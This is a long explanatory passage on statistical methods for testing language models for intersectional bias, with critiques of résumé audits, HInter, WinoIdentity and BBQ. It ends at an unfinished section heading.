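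Publishing the score for every cell shows which cells produce a contrast. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports these scores for Llama 3 8B, with 50 observations per cell. On its measure of how strongly the output expresses race, the contrast across race (Black versus white) and gender (female versus male) was +0.168. The cell averages show that Black female cues scored 0.216 above neutral, while no male cue scored more than 0.004 above it. An unusually low score in one of the other cells could have produced the same contrast.

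### What a model assumes when the prompt leaves race out

In the invented example, averaging over race gave Black and white women equal weight. Many tests never mention race, so the weights depend on whom the model takes "a woman" to be. Suppose that the program reads "a woman" and "a man" as white 90% of the time and as Black 10% of the time, and that its acceptance rates mix in the same proportions:

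"a woman": 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 60 = 69%

"a man": 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 70 = 61%

Women now appear to be 8 points ahead, although Black women still trail Black men by 10. A test of race can mislead in the same way. If the program reads "a Black applicant" and "a white applicant" as men 80% of the time, it accepts 68% of the Black applicants and 62% of the white applicants. In both single-attribute tests, the program would then appear to favour the group that usually faces discrimination, even though Black women trail both white women and Black men by 10 points.

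This mixture is a simplifying assumption. A model may score someone without first assigning them a race, and its score when race is uncertain may not fall proportionally between its scores when race is clear.

The idea that people fill in missing attributes has more support. Social psychologists call one version of it the intersectional invisibility hypothesis, which says that people with two or more subordinate identities tend to be overlooked because they don't fit the typical image of those groups. For example, "woman" brings to mind a white woman, and "Black person" brings to mind a Black man. *Intersectional Invisibility in Women’s Diversity Interventions* reports that stereotypes of white women overlap heavily with those of women in general, while stereotypes of other women overlap less. *Multi-region investigation of ‘man’ as default in attitudes* describes a similar result for race.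 Of the 15 stereotypes participants listed most often for Black men, 11 matched common stereotypes of Black people, compared with only five for Black women. The male default varies by race, since people in the United States are less likely to picture a man when they imagine an Asian person than when they imagine a white person.

Researchers have found related patterns in the text that language models learn from by using word embeddings, which represent each word based on the words that appear near it. *Intersectional Male-Centric and White-Centric Biases in Collective Concepts* (2024) found that the concepts "person", "woman" and "man" were all more closely associated with white people. *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* matched each trait to the group that English text most associates with it, and 59% of the traits were matched to white men and 5% to Black women.

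For language models themselves, the evidence is more mixed. Tan and Lee (2025), in *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, gave five fairly small models 100 social scenarios involving two characters with the unisex names Alex and Blake. The models wrote one character's reply, with and without demographic labels for the pair. Tan and Lee converted each reply to a vector and calculated the cosine distance between the labelled and unlabelled versions:

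C = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The distance is zero when two vectors point in the same direction, so a small distance means the label barely changed the reply. When the label described the speaker, "Caucasian" was the race closest to the unlabelled reply in three of the five models, and "abled" was the closest disability label in all five. Among the gender labels, "male" was closest in two models and "female" in two. No character received labels for two attributes, so the experiment can't show whether the models picture an unspecified woman as white.

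Other tests also suggest a racial default. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that models used as judges, with no demographic profile in the prompt, agreed more closely with white annotators than with Black or Asian ones, but about equally with women and men. This measures whose opinions a model's answers resemble, which may differ from the race the model assumes by default. *The Personality Trap* (2026) tested that assumption more directly by having models generate personas from answers to personality tests. Most of the personas were white, although 35% of those from one Claude model were Asian.

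The largest of these studies suggests that no single default holds across templates. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 1.5 million profiles of American workers in 41 occupations from four models, without specifying race or gender. The models often repeated one race within an occupation. In the median occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 gave 97% of its profiles the same race, and Gemini 2.5 gave 62%. But the favoured race changed with the job. Gemini made 99.9% of its housekeepers Hispanic, and the share of biologists that Mistral-medium made Asian was 87 percentage points above the actual American share.

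A default that varies by occupation could produce a confusing test. With the invented acceptance rates, the gender gap in a prompt that leaves out race is

gap = 10 × (w₁ + w₂ − 1) points

where w₁ is the proportion of the time the program reads "a woman" as white, and w₂ is the same proportion for "a man". If both are 0.9 for lawyers and 0.1 for housekeepers, women will be 8 points ahead in the first template and 8 points behind in the second. The average gap is zero, and a tester might blame the difference on wording. Stating race in both templates removes the guesswork, although explicit labels may also trigger a chat model's trained caution.

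### Finding the worst-off cell and finding an interaction

A group can be the worst off without an interaction, and an interaction can work against a group that isn't the worst off. Three more invented programs show why a tester needs to check for both:

| Program | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Lowest rate | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 70% | 60% | Black women | 0 |
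| B | 60% | 80% | 50% | 55% | Black men | −15 points |
| C | 80% | 70% | 70% | 40% | Black women | −20 points |

Program A subtracts 10 points for being Black and 10 for being a woman. Black women lose 20, the sum of the two penalties, so the program has no intersectional bias in the statistical sense. They are still worse off than everyone else, and neither single-attribute gap shows the 20-point difference. A tester who investigates only when the interaction contrast is large would overlook Black women.

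Under program B, adding the separate effects of race and gender gives an expected rate for Black women of 80 + 50 − 60 = 70%. Their actual rate is 55%, so the combination lowers it by 15 points, but Black men have an even lower rate, 50%. Program C has both problems.

The contrast also doesn't identify which group a program treats unusually. In the first example, Black women and white men both had the low rate of 60%, and a penalty for either group could explain the contrast of −20. A gap can mislead in a similar way. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026) examined how three models rated AI companion personas of different races, and found that Ministral-14B's large racial gaps in aggression came mainly from an unusually low score for the white persona and less from high scores for the others.

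Adding prompts with one marker and prompts with none can help to locate the unusual cell. If the two attributes act separately, then

predicted score for "a Black woman" = score for "a Black person" + score for "a woman" − score for "a person"

*On intersectionality* made this kind of comparison in an experiment with human participants. Each participant rated several social roles on scales between opposites, with race and gender held constant. Ratings of white men, Black men and white women were consistent with adding the separate effects of race and gender, but ratings of Black women were not. They resembled the ratings people gave when the description mentioned neither race nor gender.

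Comparing a combined prompt with the average of the single-attribute prompts can't establish an interaction. *Intersectional Bias in Causal Language Models* (2021) used that comparison for the sentiment of generated text. "An autistic Muslim man" scored 0.12, while prompts that gave only his gender, disability or religion scored 0.22, 0.28 and 0.21, an average of 0.24. But the combined score would also fall below the average if each attribute lowered the score separately and the penalties simply added up. If a prompt with no marker scored 0.30, the separate penalties would be 0.08, 0.02 and 0.09, and subtracting all three would give 0.11, almost exactly the observed score. If the unmarked prompt scored 0.25, the same calculation would predict 0.21, and the combination itself would be lowering the score by a further 0.09.

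The additive prediction can also be wrong because it relies on single-attribute prompts. If a model treats "a woman" as white by default, the prediction for Black women is partly based on results for white women. The contrast between four fully specified cells avoids this problem, so it should be the main measure of interaction.

### Why an interaction depends on the scale

Suppose a moderation program wrongly removes 10% of harmless comments by white men, 20% of those by white women, 20% of those by Black men and 40% of those by Black women. The gender gap is 10 points among white writers and 20 points among Black writers, so the contrast is +10 points. But in both racial groups the program removes women's harmless comments twice as often as men's, so someone who compares ratios would find no interaction.

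The answer changes again if we count the comments that the program keeps. It keeps 90% of white men's comments, 80% of white women's, 80% of Black men's and 60% of Black women's. The rate for white women is 0.89 times the rate for white men, but the rate for Black women is only 0.75 times the rate for Black men. Log odds, the scale that Tamkin and colleagues used for Claude 2.0, give a third result. The odds of removal are 2.25 times as high for women as for men among white writers and 2.67 times as high among Black writers, so a small interaction remains.

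The program's decisions are the same whichever scale is used. If each group posts 1,000 harmless comments, white women lose 100 more than white men, and Black women lose 200 more than Black men. Differences in percentage points reflect those losses directly and usually suit a test of harm. Log odds are useful for comparing decisions with very different approval rates, but the interaction in log odds can be zero even when the numbers of people harmed are unequal. Testers should choose the scale before they see the results and publish all four groups' rates so that others can recalculate.

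The first invented program has an interaction on every one of these scales. Women had higher rates than men among white applicants and lower rates among Black applicants. On any scale that preserves the order of the rates, those two gaps still have opposite signs, so they can't be equal.

### How many prompts an interaction needs

Measuring an interaction takes more data than measuring a difference between women and men. Suppose that a tester runs N unrelated prompts, a quarter of them in each cell, and that scores within a cell have a standard deviation of σ. The average gender gap compares one half of the prompts with the other:

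SE(gender gap) = √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction contrast combines four averages, each based on only a quarter of the prompts:

SE(contrast) = √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

With 400 prompts and a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error is 1.5 points for the gender gap and 3.0 points for the contrast. Because precision grows with the square root of the number of prompts, detecting a contrast takes four times as many prompts as detecting a gender gap of the same size. If the contrast is half as large as the gender gap, it takes 16 times as many.

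Using the same templates in all four cells can reduce this cost. Let ρ be the correlation, from template to template, between the gender gap for Black applicants and the gender gap for white applicants. If the two gaps vary by the same amount, the number of templates needed for the contrast, relative to the number needed for an equally large gender gap, is

4 × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

At a correlation of zero, the factor is again four. It falls to about 2.2 at a correlation of 0.3, and at 0.6 the two measurements need equal numbers of templates. The correlation will be high if some templates show a gender gap in both racial groups and others show it in neither. Testers can estimate the correlation from a small pilot test.

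Detecting a bias that depends on two attributes can require a large sample. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, the racial gap in callbacks from sales employers differed by 1.5 points between women and men, with a standard error of 2.3. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, the difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error. Detecting a 1.5-point difference would therefore have required about 18 times as many résumés, or roughly 10,000 in each group. A tester can run that many prompts through a language model in a day, but the prompts need to cover many templates.

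Some prompts also produce no usable comparison. Boufaied and colleagues tested six models on questions about people of different races, genders and economic positions. When the text left the answer open, the models mostly answered, correctly, that they couldn't tell. This left few answers from which to measure differences between subgroups. A test with thousands of prompts can therefore have very little data for some combinations of attributes.

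### How quickly the cells multiply

The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of markers. The test set that Khan and colleagues built, WinoIdentity, has 25 markers for ten attributes. It combines each marker with two genders, which makes 50 cells, but never combines race with disability or age with religion. Seven attributes have two markers each, race and disability have four, and religion has three. Choosing one marker for every attribute and a gender would give

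2 × 2⁷ × 4 × 4 × 3 = 12,288 cells

A fully crossed version of the set's 1,575 base sentences would need more than 19 million prompts for each way of inserting the markers, compared with 81,900 now. It would also produce bizarre prompts, such as one describing "the old, thin, disabled, transgender, English-speaking, immigrant, gay, poor, Asian, Muslim nurse". A model's reaction to that phrase reveals little about how it treats any real nurse.

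Crossing two of the ten attributes at a time, along with gender, would need only 556 cells, and every prompt would still read fairly naturally. Khan and colleagues suggest another way to reduce the amount of testing, by sampling the questions or markers in a way that preserves statistical guarantees for all groups.

### Noise in the gap between best and worst

With many cells, researchers often summarise the results as the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Khan and colleagues do this for each attribute. The weakness of the measure is that it grows with the number of cells even when a model treats everyone alike, because more cells give chance more opportunities to produce an extreme score. If every cell has the same true score and independent, normally distributed errors of equal size, the expected gap is:

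| Cells | Expected gap between best and worst, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 2.06 |
| 8 | 2.85 |
| 50 | 4.50 |
| 12,288 | about 7.8 |

In WinoIdentity, a comparison of "he" and "she" has two cells, one by age has four, and one by race has eight. A tester can't fairly rank these attributes by their largest gaps without accounting for the number of cells.

Chance variation between sentences probably matters little here, because each cell contains nearly 800 sentences of each type. Even if the differences between cells varied from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of 0.3, noise would produce an eight-cell gap of only about 0.03, far below the gaps of 0.2 to 0.4 found for several attributes. The choice of words is a greater concern, because placebo words also change the scores and adding sentences doesn't average out a word's peculiarities. An attribute with four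 markers has more chances to include an odd word than one with two.

Other summaries of the spread between groups have the same problem. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) includes a demonstration that noise inflates the average deviation, the maximum deviation and the variance. The variance has a simple correction:

corrected variance = observed variance of the cell scores − average squared standard error

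If the scores of eight cells have an observed variance of 6 and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the corrected variance is 6 − 2² = 2. The standard deviation between cells is then about 1.4 points instead of 2.4. When the subtraction gives a negative number, analysts usually report zero. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) develops a related estimator that also gives the uncertainty of the result.

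A tester can check whether the gap between the best and worst cells could be due to chance by shuffling the cell labels at random within each template and recalculating the gap several thousand times. The shuffled gaps show how large a gap to expect from this number of cells if identity makes no difference. If the observed gap is larger than nearly all of the shuffled gaps, it is hard to attribute to chance.

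### Testing many cells without being misled

Running a significance test on each cell separately creates a similar problem. Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2024), in *Who is better at math, Jenny or Jingzhen?*, used names to represent 40 combinations of gender and ethnicity, and measured how readily language models connected them with 730 descriptions. They counted a group as linked to a description if the result was significant at the 1% level. In Llama 3 8B, 147 descriptions, or 20%, had such a link.

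If the 40 tests for a description were independent and the model had no stereotypes, the probability of at least one false link would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. About 241 descriptions would then have links by chance, more than the 147 the researchers found. The tests probably aren't independent, so 241 is only a rough guide, but the total of 147 isn't evidence of stereotyping by itself. The content of the links is more persuasive, because links between Chinese women and "good at math" and between Arab men and "terrorist" are unlikely to be due to chance.

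The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 40 tests, a 1% level becomes 0.025%, and a score must lie about 3.5 standard errors from the average, instead of 2.3, to count as significant. This keeps false alarms rare but misses more real biases. A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of false results among those reported. Van der Linden and colleagues used this method for their comparisons across groups and models.

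A joint test checks whether a set of interactions could all be zero. In *Stereotypically Yours*, GPT-5-nano's aggression scores had four statistically significant interactions between race and gender, all in the same direction, but the joint test gave a p-value of 0.066, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Each interaction compared another racial group's gender gap with the gap for white personas. If the gap for white personas happened to be unusually large, it would push all four interactions in the same direction, so they shouldn't count as four separate findings.

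#### Pooling the cells

Multilevel models handle many small cells by estimating them together. Epidemiologists developed a version for intersectional research called MAIHDA, short for multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy. For response i in cell j, the model is

yᵢⱼ = β₀ + (separate effects of race, gender and the other attributes) + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

The term uⱼ is the part of a cell's average that the separate effects don't explain, and eᵢⱼ is the variation within the cell. The model treats the values of uⱼ as draws from a normal distribution and estimates how widely they vary. It then pulls each cell towards its additive prediction, multiplying the raw deviation by

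variance of u / (variance of u + squared standard error of the cell)

Suppose the deviations have a variance of 4 and a cell's score has a standard error of 3 points. The multiplier is 4 / (4 + 9), or 0.31, so the estimate for a cell 6 points below its prediction is 1.8 points below. If more prompts reduced the standard error to 1 point, the multiplier would be 0.8 and the estimate would be 4.8 points below.

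Pooling keeps a tester from overinterpreting a thinly tested cell, but it can also shrink a real bias. If the tested model treats 49 groups consistently and singles out one, the effects don't fit the assumption of a normal distribution, and pooling will make that group look more ordinary than it is. Four cells are too few to estimate the variance of u well, so the simple contrast is better in that case. The results also depend on the scale, because the statistical model defines an interaction as a departure from an additive prediction.

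#### Searching for the worst subgroup

Kearns and colleagues, who coined the term "fairness gerrymandering", proposed searching for the subgroup that a program treats worst. Their auditing algorithm searches the groups that simple rules can define, such as combinations of race, gender and age, without testing each one in turn. It scores a group by multiplying its gap by its share of the population, so a large gap for a tiny group may count for less than a moderate gap for a large one. Kearns and colleagues proved that the search can be computationally very hard in the worst case, though practical approximations often work.

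In an identity probe, the tester decides how many prompts each group receives, so the groups' shares of the prompts may not resemble those in any real population. Weighting by these shares would make a group's treatment count for more just because the tester gave it more prompts. The tester could instead weight by each group's share of the system's actual users, or set a minimum number of prompts per cell and leave out the weighting.

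Whatever the weights, the worst subgroup in a search will usually look worse than it is, because the search tends to pick groups whose scores are worse by chance. Testers can correct for this by searching with half of the templates and measuring the chosen group again with the other half. The second measurement avoids this selection effect but uses only half the data. A search also cannot find a bias involving an attribute that the tester left out.

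#### Choosing combinations in advance

A tester can avoid most of the correction for multiple comparisons by testing only a few combinations. At an overall significance level of 5%, a result must be about 2.6 standard errors from zero to count as significant with five chosen comparisons, and about 4.6 with all 12,288 cells. The tester can also use the saved prompts on the chosen cells.

People whom the system affects are well placed to help choose which combinations of attributes to test. The plaintiffs in *DeGraffenreid* knew to count Black women without a statistical search. Specialists can help too. Boufaied and colleagues mention test sets on ageism, colorism and disability whose developers consulted sociologists and human rights experts. Khan and colleagues also want stakeholders to help decide how much disparity is unacceptable, since no statistical calculation can settle that.

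The choice of contrasts depends on who takes part. A panel that knows a great deal about prejudice in hiring may still fail to anticipate a bias that comes from a peculiarity of the training data. It may also leave out groups too small or too marginalised to have a representative. Testers can reduce these risks by recording the chosen contrasts in advance, giving them most of the prompts, and using the rest for a wider search. Anything the search finds needs a new test with fresh templates before anyone treats it as established.

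## What tests that combine identities have found

Race and gender are easiest to test together in hiring, because most first names signal both. A tester who repeats Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with a language model in place of the employer gets results for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and only has to report them separately. Other researchers have built combined tests from film reviews, pronoun puzzles and questions about stereotypes. These tests cover more identities, but it is often harder to tell what their scores measure.

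### Résumé audits

An, Huang, Lin and Tai ran one of the largest audits, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024). They randomised résumés, gave each a name typical of one gender and race, and asked OpenAI's GPT to score it from 0 to 100. The version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 covers about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs and five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Women scored higher than men with similar qualifications, while Black men scored lower. If an employer hired everyone above a cut-off, these differences would change an applicant's chances by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

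Invented scores with the same pattern show what a single-attribute test would make of it:

| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 80.0 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| Black applicants | 79.7 | 80.4 | 80.05 |

Black men score 0.3 points lower than white men, while Black women score the same as white women. A test of race alone would average these results and show a penalty of 0.15 points for Black applicants, which is accurate for neither men nor women.

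Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found a sharper contrast. They tested three embedding models built on Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, by measuring how closely résumés with different names matched job descriptions in nine occupations. They then counted how often one group had a statistically significant advantage:

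| Names compared | Models favoured the first group | Models favoured the second group |
|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 85% | 9% |
| Men's and women's | 52% | 11% |
| Black men's and Black women's | 15% | 67% |

The models usually favoured Black women over Black men, although a reader would expect from the first two rows alone that Black women would do worst. The models never favoured Black men over white men. The percentages measure how often a difference appeared, not how large it was. The 67% in the last row is 18 of only 27 combinations of three models and nine occupations.

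Chat models often lean the other way on race and gender. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested thirteen of them on the two attributes separately. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one to favour white candidates and the only one to significantly favour men, by 1.92 percentage points. When its decisions differed within a pair, it chose the man 1,750 times and the woman 827 times. Those figures imply that it judged about 48,000 pairs and that its decisions differed in about 5% of them. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points and DeepSeek-V3.1 by 2.12, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed almost no gender gap.

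The models that favoured women most also tended to favour Black candidates, which fits the idea that similar training pushed both preferences in the same direction. The models' age doesn't fully explain the differences between them, because Claude 3 Haiku dates from early 2024 and had the largest gap in favour of women. Separate tests of gender and race can't show how any of these models treats Black men, because a model could favour Black candidates on average by strongly favouring Black women while still penalising Black men.

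*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) looked for such cases by comparing résumés from six race-gender groups with identical résumés that had no name. The results varied by model, job and group. In one Gemini setting, only Black men received lower scores for a human-resources job, with an effect size of 1.3. The effect size here is Cohen's *d*:

d = (difference between the two average scores) / (standard deviation within the groups)

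A *d* above 0.8 usually counts as large, but *d* divides the score difference by the standard deviation, which is tiny when a model gives nearly the same score every time. With a standard deviation of half a point, a one-point penalty on a 100-point scale gives a *d* of 2. The study recorded some values above 2.0 and attributes them partly to this low variation. The result for Black men was also exploratory and significant only without a correction for multiple tests. With six independent comparisons at the 5% level, a fair model would produce at least one false positive 26% of the time.

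### HInter and its hidden errors

Résumé audits test combinations that someone chose in advance. Souani, Soremekun and colleagues (2025), in *HINTER*, tried to find combinations automatically in existing texts. Their program, usually written HInter, works in three steps:

1. **Mutation.** The program searches a text for a word from each of two lists, such as one for race and one for gender. It replaces the first word, then the second, then both, which gives three new versions.
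2. **Grammar check.** Software analyses the parts of speech and the relations between words. The program discards a version if its structure differs too much from the original, which removed about 98% of the new texts.
3. **Comparison of outputs.** The model under test labels each version. If the label for the doubly changed text differs from the original label, the program records an intersectional bias. If neither single change had altered the label, the program calls the bias hidden.

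The word lists cover race, gender and body, and come from a collection of social media posts. The researchers applied them to film reviews and four kinds of legal text. They tested GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and 16 smaller models, which were versions of BERT and related models trained for the legal tasks. All of these models are now several generations old.

Changing two identity attributes at once altered the label in 14.61% of the texts that passed the grammar check. In 16.62% of those cases, the error was hidden, meaning that neither change alone altered the label. Hidden errors therefore made up about 2.4% of the texts, or one in 41.

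The overall figure combines very different tasks:

| Task | Possible labels | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | Smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 2 | 7.1% | 3.5% | Not tested |
| Subject of US contract clauses | 100, choose one | 7.0% | 25.4% | 0–1.1% |
| Subject of US Supreme Court cases | 14, choose one | 21.3% | 12.3% | 1.0–4.8% |
| Violations in human rights cases | 11, choose any | 59.0% | 51.7% | 3.8–5.1% |
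| Subjects of EU laws | 100, choose any | 91.0% | 89.6% | 19.0–23.0% |

For EU laws, a model picks all the relevant subjects from a list of 100, and any change in its picks counts as bias. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also did badly at this task, with F1 scores of 0.31 and 0.21, compared with about 0.7 for the smaller models. A model that is mostly guessing may change its picks after any edit. Souani and colleagues did not try a placebo word, so their test can't separate a reaction to identity from this instability.

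Single-attribute tests can also miss an error when two effects only add together, without interacting. Suppose a model calls a review positive if it scores above 0.50, and the original scores 0.56. Two identity changes each lower the score by 0.04. Either change alone leaves the review positive at 0.52, but both together lower it to 0.48 and flip the label. Single-attribute tests would have detected both effects if the researchers had recorded scores instead of labels.

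Souani and colleagues also report that single-attribute tests missed five times as many biased texts as combined tests did. They found 57,160 combined errors with no matching single-attribute error, and 11,705 single-attribute errors with no matching combined error. But the program found almost five times as many combined errors overall, so the unmatched proportions were nearly identical, at 17.0% of combined errors and 16.6% of single-attribute errors.

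The more serious problem is that the changed words may not describe the same people. In one published example from GPT-3.5, a film review mentions "people who make the world laugh" and "British moviegoers". The program changes "people" to "trans women" and "British" to "Pakistani", so the new text mentions trans women and Pakistani moviegoers but doesn't describe anyone as both Pakistani and trans. In the other example, the program changes "people" to "non-masculine people" and "cute" to "manly", although "cute" described the film, *The Aristocats*.

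The program checks only that a text contains a word from each list. The two words may describe the same person in some texts, but only by chance. The 14.61% therefore measures how often two identity-related edits change a label, not how often these models mistreat people with two particular identities.

### WinoIdentity and its confidence gaps

WinoIdentity, the test set that Khan and colleagues built from WinoBias, avoids this problem by attaching both identities to one person. In "The physician saw the nurse and called her to do the CPR", the pronoun gives the nurse a gender, and the researchers add a second identity by writing "the young nurse" or "the disabled nurse". Each of the 1,575 base sentences comes with two pronouns and 26 options for the marker, counting no marker as one. The researchers put the marker on the occupation that the pronoun refers to, on the other occupation, or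 on both:

1,575 × 2 × 26 × 3 = 245,700 prompts

In symbols, Khan and colleagues' measure of confidence is

C = P(correct occupation) − P(other occupation)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the occupation as its next word. A score near 1 means that the model is confident and right, 0 means that it can't decide, and a negative score means that it prefers the wrong occupation. For each attribute, the researchers report the gap between the best and worst combinations of marker and pronoun. The table gives these gaps for sentences in which grammar settles the answer, with the marker on the correct occupation:

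| Attribute | Llama 3 70B | Mixtral | Mistral 7B | Pythia | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender only, no marker | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Economic status | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Body type | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Race | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Religion | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

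All five models date from 2023 or 2024. The paper's headline figure of 40% comes from the largest gap, 0.40. When the best and worst markers are compared, the gap tends to be larger by chance for attributes with more markers. Economic status has only two, "rich" and "poor", so chance can't explain why it ranks high.

The gap could come from two separate effects added together, without any interaction. With markers for economic status, Mistral's confidence was on average 0.11 higher for "he" than for "she". If "rich" and "poor" differed by 0.29 for both pronouns, the two effects would add up to 0.40. The scores for all four combinations would show whether the difference between "rich" and "poor" was the same for both pronouns.

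Pythia had some of the smallest gaps and was also the weakest model. Even without markers, its average confidence was only about 0.3 on these sentences, which left little room for differences between groups.

The results by occupation come closer to showing a combined disadvantage. In sentences where the pronoun referred to a mechanic, Mistral's average confidence for "she" or "her" was −0.065, meaning the model slightly preferred the wrong occupation. The average fell to −0.11 when the sentence described the mechanic as transgender and to −0.24 when it described her as gay. The model was confident and correct about male mechanics.

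However, these comparisons are between women without an identity marker and women with one, and the other person in the marked sentences also had a marker, such as "heterosexual". The fairer comparison is between gay and heterosexual women, alongside the same comparison for men. The sample is also small. If the 792 sentences of this type are spread evenly over 40 occupations, each occupation has about 20.

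#### Whether the models were reciting sentences from memory

Even words such as "White" and "cisgender" lowered the models' confidence, and Khan and colleagues attributed the drop to memorised text. WinoBias had been public since 2018, so a model might have seen its sentences during training and do worse when someone changes them.

The alternative explanation, which also applies to the placebo words, is that the added word takes next-word probability away from the occupation. For example, a model might give "nurse" a probability of 0.85 and "physician" 0.05. If "the nurse" in the sentence becomes "the young nurse", the model might give "young" 0.55, "nurse" 0.30 and "physician" 0.05. Its measured confidence, which is the difference between the probabilities of the two occupations, falls from 0.80 to 0.25, although the total probability of the words that refer to the nurse is still 0.85.

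The three positions for the marker allow a test of this explanation. The table covers the sentences that grammar settles:

| Position of the marker | Llama 3 accuracy | Llama 3 confidence | Mistral accuracy | Mistral confidence | Falcon accuracy | Falcon confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 0.81 | 87.5% | 0.69 | 87.7% | 0.49 |
| Correct occupation | 93.7% | 0.26 | 76.7% | 0.14 | 69.8% | 0.10 |
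| Other occupation | 94.5% | 0.74 | 91.7% | 0.67 | 94.5% | 0.47 |
| Both | 91.6% | 0.23 | 88.7% | 0.24 | 87.2% | 0.18 |

When both occupations have a marker, accuracy in Mistral and Falcon returns almost exactly to its original level. Mixtral and Pythia show the same recovery. If the models were reproducing memorized text, two unfamiliar words should lower accuracy at least as much as one. The scoring explanation predicts the recovery, because both occupations lose probability and neither gains an advantage. It also predicts that confidence will stay low, and that accuracy will rise when only the wrong occupation has a marker.

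Llama 3 is the exception, since its accuracy was lowest with two markers. Memorisation may be part of the reason, though longer sentences could also be harder for it. The researchers could test this by writing new sentences with the same grammar and checking whether a marker lowers accuracy less on those. They could also count "the young nurse" as a correct answer.

The scoring problem also affects the gaps between groups. If a model is more likely to repeat "poor" than "rich" before an occupation, it will seem less confident about poor people even when it handles both sentences equally well.

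### BBQ's questions about two identities

BBQ, which Parrish and colleagues released in 2022, uses multiple-choice questions instead of next-word probabilities. One passage mentions a Black man and a white woman, and the question is who was trying to buy drugs. The ambiguous version doesn't include enough information to answer, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A longer version adds that the woman was looking for drugs and the man was lost. Other questions reverse the wording and ask, for example, who was *not* involved in a theft.

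The benchmark calculates a bias score from the answers that name a person:

s = 2 × (answers that fit the stereotype) / (answers that name a person) − 1

The score is 1 if every answer counted fits the stereotype, 0 if half do, and −1 if none do. For ambiguous questions, the benchmark multiplies this score by the share of wrong answers, so a model that is right 99% of the time can't score above 0.01, even if all its mistakes fit the stereotype.

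BBQ has two sets of questions that combine attributes: 15,960 on race and gender, and 11,160 on race and economic status. Its creators tested three language models that are now obsolete. According to Boufaied and colleagues, the tests showed no clear pattern for race and gender, and a small effect for race and economic status that was stronger in ambiguous questions.

Boufaied and colleagues repeated the test on six models released in 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. All except Llama 3 recognised at least 99% of the ambiguous questions about race and gender as unanswerable, and 82% to 91% of those about race and economic status. For Llama 3, the figures were 24% and 46%.

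When the text contained the answer, all six models did worse on questions about race and economic status if the correct answer contradicted a stereotype. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 80% of the time when the answer fitted the stereotype and 67% when it didn't. Gemma 3 had the widest gap, at 76% and 58%. The bias scores on these questions, from 0.23 to 0.31, are less informative. The published accuracies imply that roughly 60% of the correct answers fitted a stereotype, so even a perfect model would score about 0.2.

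For race and gender, the researchers report the opposite pattern, with five of the six models more accurate when the correct answer contradicted the stereotype. This result is doubtful. Gemini 2.5 Flash was 92% accurate but had a bias score of 0.99, which means that almost all its answers fitted the stereotype. In a balanced set of questions, the correct answer would fit the stereotype only half the time. Even if the 8% of answers it got wrong all fitted the stereotype, only 58% of its answers would fit, giving a bias score of 0.16.

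Either very few questions had an answer that contradicted the stereotype, or the labelling was wrong. The bias score also matches the accuracy on counter-stereotypical questions to two decimal places for all six models. Two different measurements would rarely match six times, so there may be a coding or copying error.

The choice of questions limits both results. The researchers kept only questions in which the two people differ in both race and gender, such as a Black man and a white woman. If a model wrongly blames the Black man, the mistake could come from his race, his gender or the combination. The discarded questions, in which the two people differ in only one of these attributes, would have helped to separate these explanations.

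#### Repeating each question 20 times

To measure consistency, Boufaied and colleagues selected 448 questions and asked every model each one 20 times, collecting 53,760 answers. They used a sampling temperature of 1.0, which allows a model's answers to vary.

| Model | Repeats that matched its most common answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 99.7% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.5% | 97.0% |
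| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.8% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.4% | 55.3% |

Gemma 3 was the most consistent model but only the fifth most accurate, because it repeated the same wrong answers. Rerunning such a model would show little variation and would not reveal its mistakes.

The researchers also counted the questions on which each model gave a stereotyped wrong answer at least once in 20 attempts. Llama 3 did so on all 112 ambiguous questions with negative wording, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so on none. This count exaggerates the difference between steady and variable models. A model that gives a stereotyped answer 5% of the time has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 attempts. Comparing the share of all answers that were stereotyped would be fairer.

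### ComFair and answers that change in both directions

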